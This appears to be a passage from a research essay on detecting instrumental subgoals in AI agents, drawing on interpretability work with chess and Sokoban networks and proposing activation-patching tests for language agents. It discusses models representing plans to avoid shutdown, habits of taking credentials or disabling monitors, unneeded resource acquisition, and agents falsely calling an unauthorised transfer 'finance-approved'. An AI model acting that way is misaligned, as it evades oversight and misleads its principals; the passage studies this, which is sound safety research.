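A probe that detects "shutdown" or "resources" in a language model's activations may show only that the text mentions them. At beginner settings, the chess model Maia-2 encoded threats that its moves did not address. A successful probe is even weaker evidence of an aim in a language model than in a chess model, because a language model represents almost any topic in its input. Probes are still useful for finding activations to test with interventions.

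A detector therefore needs cases where the means does not serve the end. Chess has stalemates and sound queen sacrifices, Sokoban has the rewarded push that closes a corridor, and the language-model studies have the useless key and the useless shortcut. If a chess network still values material that no longer helps, this suggests that it is following a heuristic or has failed to see that the material is useless. A general agent that keeps acquiring credits its task does not need may also have a different goal that the credits do serve. It can then fail the third test even though it is reasoning instrumentally, because the experimenter has not considered that goal.

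Putting an obstacle in the agent's path can help distinguish these explanations. The Sokoban network stores routes, but it forms a new one when a wall blocks the old one. An agent that acquires credits for some further purpose should likewise look for another source when the usual one is closed, and stop once it has enough for that purpose. An agent acting out of habit would be more likely to repeat a familiar action or give up. The test is imperfect, because training can also produce a habit of trying alternatives.

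A model that rarely shows instrumental behaviour may still represent instrumental plans internally. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, information about a winning line still reached the final output, but the network chose another move. A language model might similarly represent a way to avoid shutdown that its later layers suppress. Leela's search usually recovered the winning move, and longer reasoning or repeated attempts might recover a suppressed plan in an agent. However, many forgotten moves may have ranked first in an intermediate layer for superficial reasons, so a reading from such a layer is not enough to show that a plan exists.

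Caution and resource-seeking can also be habits, which affects how to correct them. A simple intervention may be enough to correct a habit, since a single direction in Leela's activations was enough to recover most of the forgotten puzzles. But if an agent derives a subgoal afresh from a goal it still has, suppressing one version may only lead it to another. The Sokoban network, for example, tended not to follow researchers' edits to its route when they would trap a box. A habit of taking credentials or disabling monitors can still do damage without any plan behind it.

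Researchers with access to a model's activations could combine these checks in the budget task. They could create pairs of runs with the same shortfall and the same transferable credits, where the transfer would solve the problem in only one run. They could then look for activations that track whether the transfer is useful rather than just the mention of credits, and patch them from the run where it doesn't help into the run where it does. If the model transfers credits only to complete the task, the patch should make it less likely to do so while it still identifies the transfer as an available action. As a control, they could patch unrelated activations.

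### Whether the lessons carry over

Games make such experiments much easier. A program can label every threat on a chessboard exactly, whereas human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 actions that the judge in *SysAdmin* had flagged. An engine or endgame database can usually show whether a sacrifice wins, but nobody can list every consequence of giving an agent more computing power. Most importantly, game researchers know the final goal. A language model's behaviour may depend on the user's request, the developer's rules and what it learned from its training text, and these can conflict.

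There are good reasons to doubt that the positive findings transfer to language agents. Before learning to complete tasks, a language model learns to predict text by people and characters with all kinds of goals, so it may represent a character's plan to escape without having that plan itself. AlphaZero never has to represent a player who wants something other than to win. Chess networks also choose a move in a single pass, while language agents can write down steps, read them back and change course over hours of work. Their subgoals might exist mainly in that written record, with no lasting counterpart in the activations. The discovery of a path channel for every direction in Sokoban therefore gives little reason to expect a similar channel for "acquire resources" in a language agent.

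The case for transfer rests more on the methods. Many chess networks are transformers, like language models, and researchers use the same probes, patches and steering on both. Training language models with rewards for checkable results also makes their situation more like AlphaZero's. The four tests don't depend on anything specific to games, and the useless key example shows that researchers can already apply a behavioural version of the third test to a language model.

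The cautions from research on games should apply to general agents more readily than the specific findings. If a probe's success does not establish that a network has an aim in a game, where the labels are exact and the goal is known, it is unlikely to do so in a general agent, where both are uncertain. The same applies to inferring a subgoal from behaviour alone.

Agents that use language might be easier to study than chess networks in one respect, because they can state their reasons. In *Instrumental Choices*, the models' ordinary messages connected the shortcut to the task in 78 of the 83 cases that a closer review supported. But a few models described their actions falsely, for example by calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Stated reasons can suggest which subgoal to look for, but the experimenter still has to vary how useful that subgoal is and see whether the model's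 computation and behaviour change in response.
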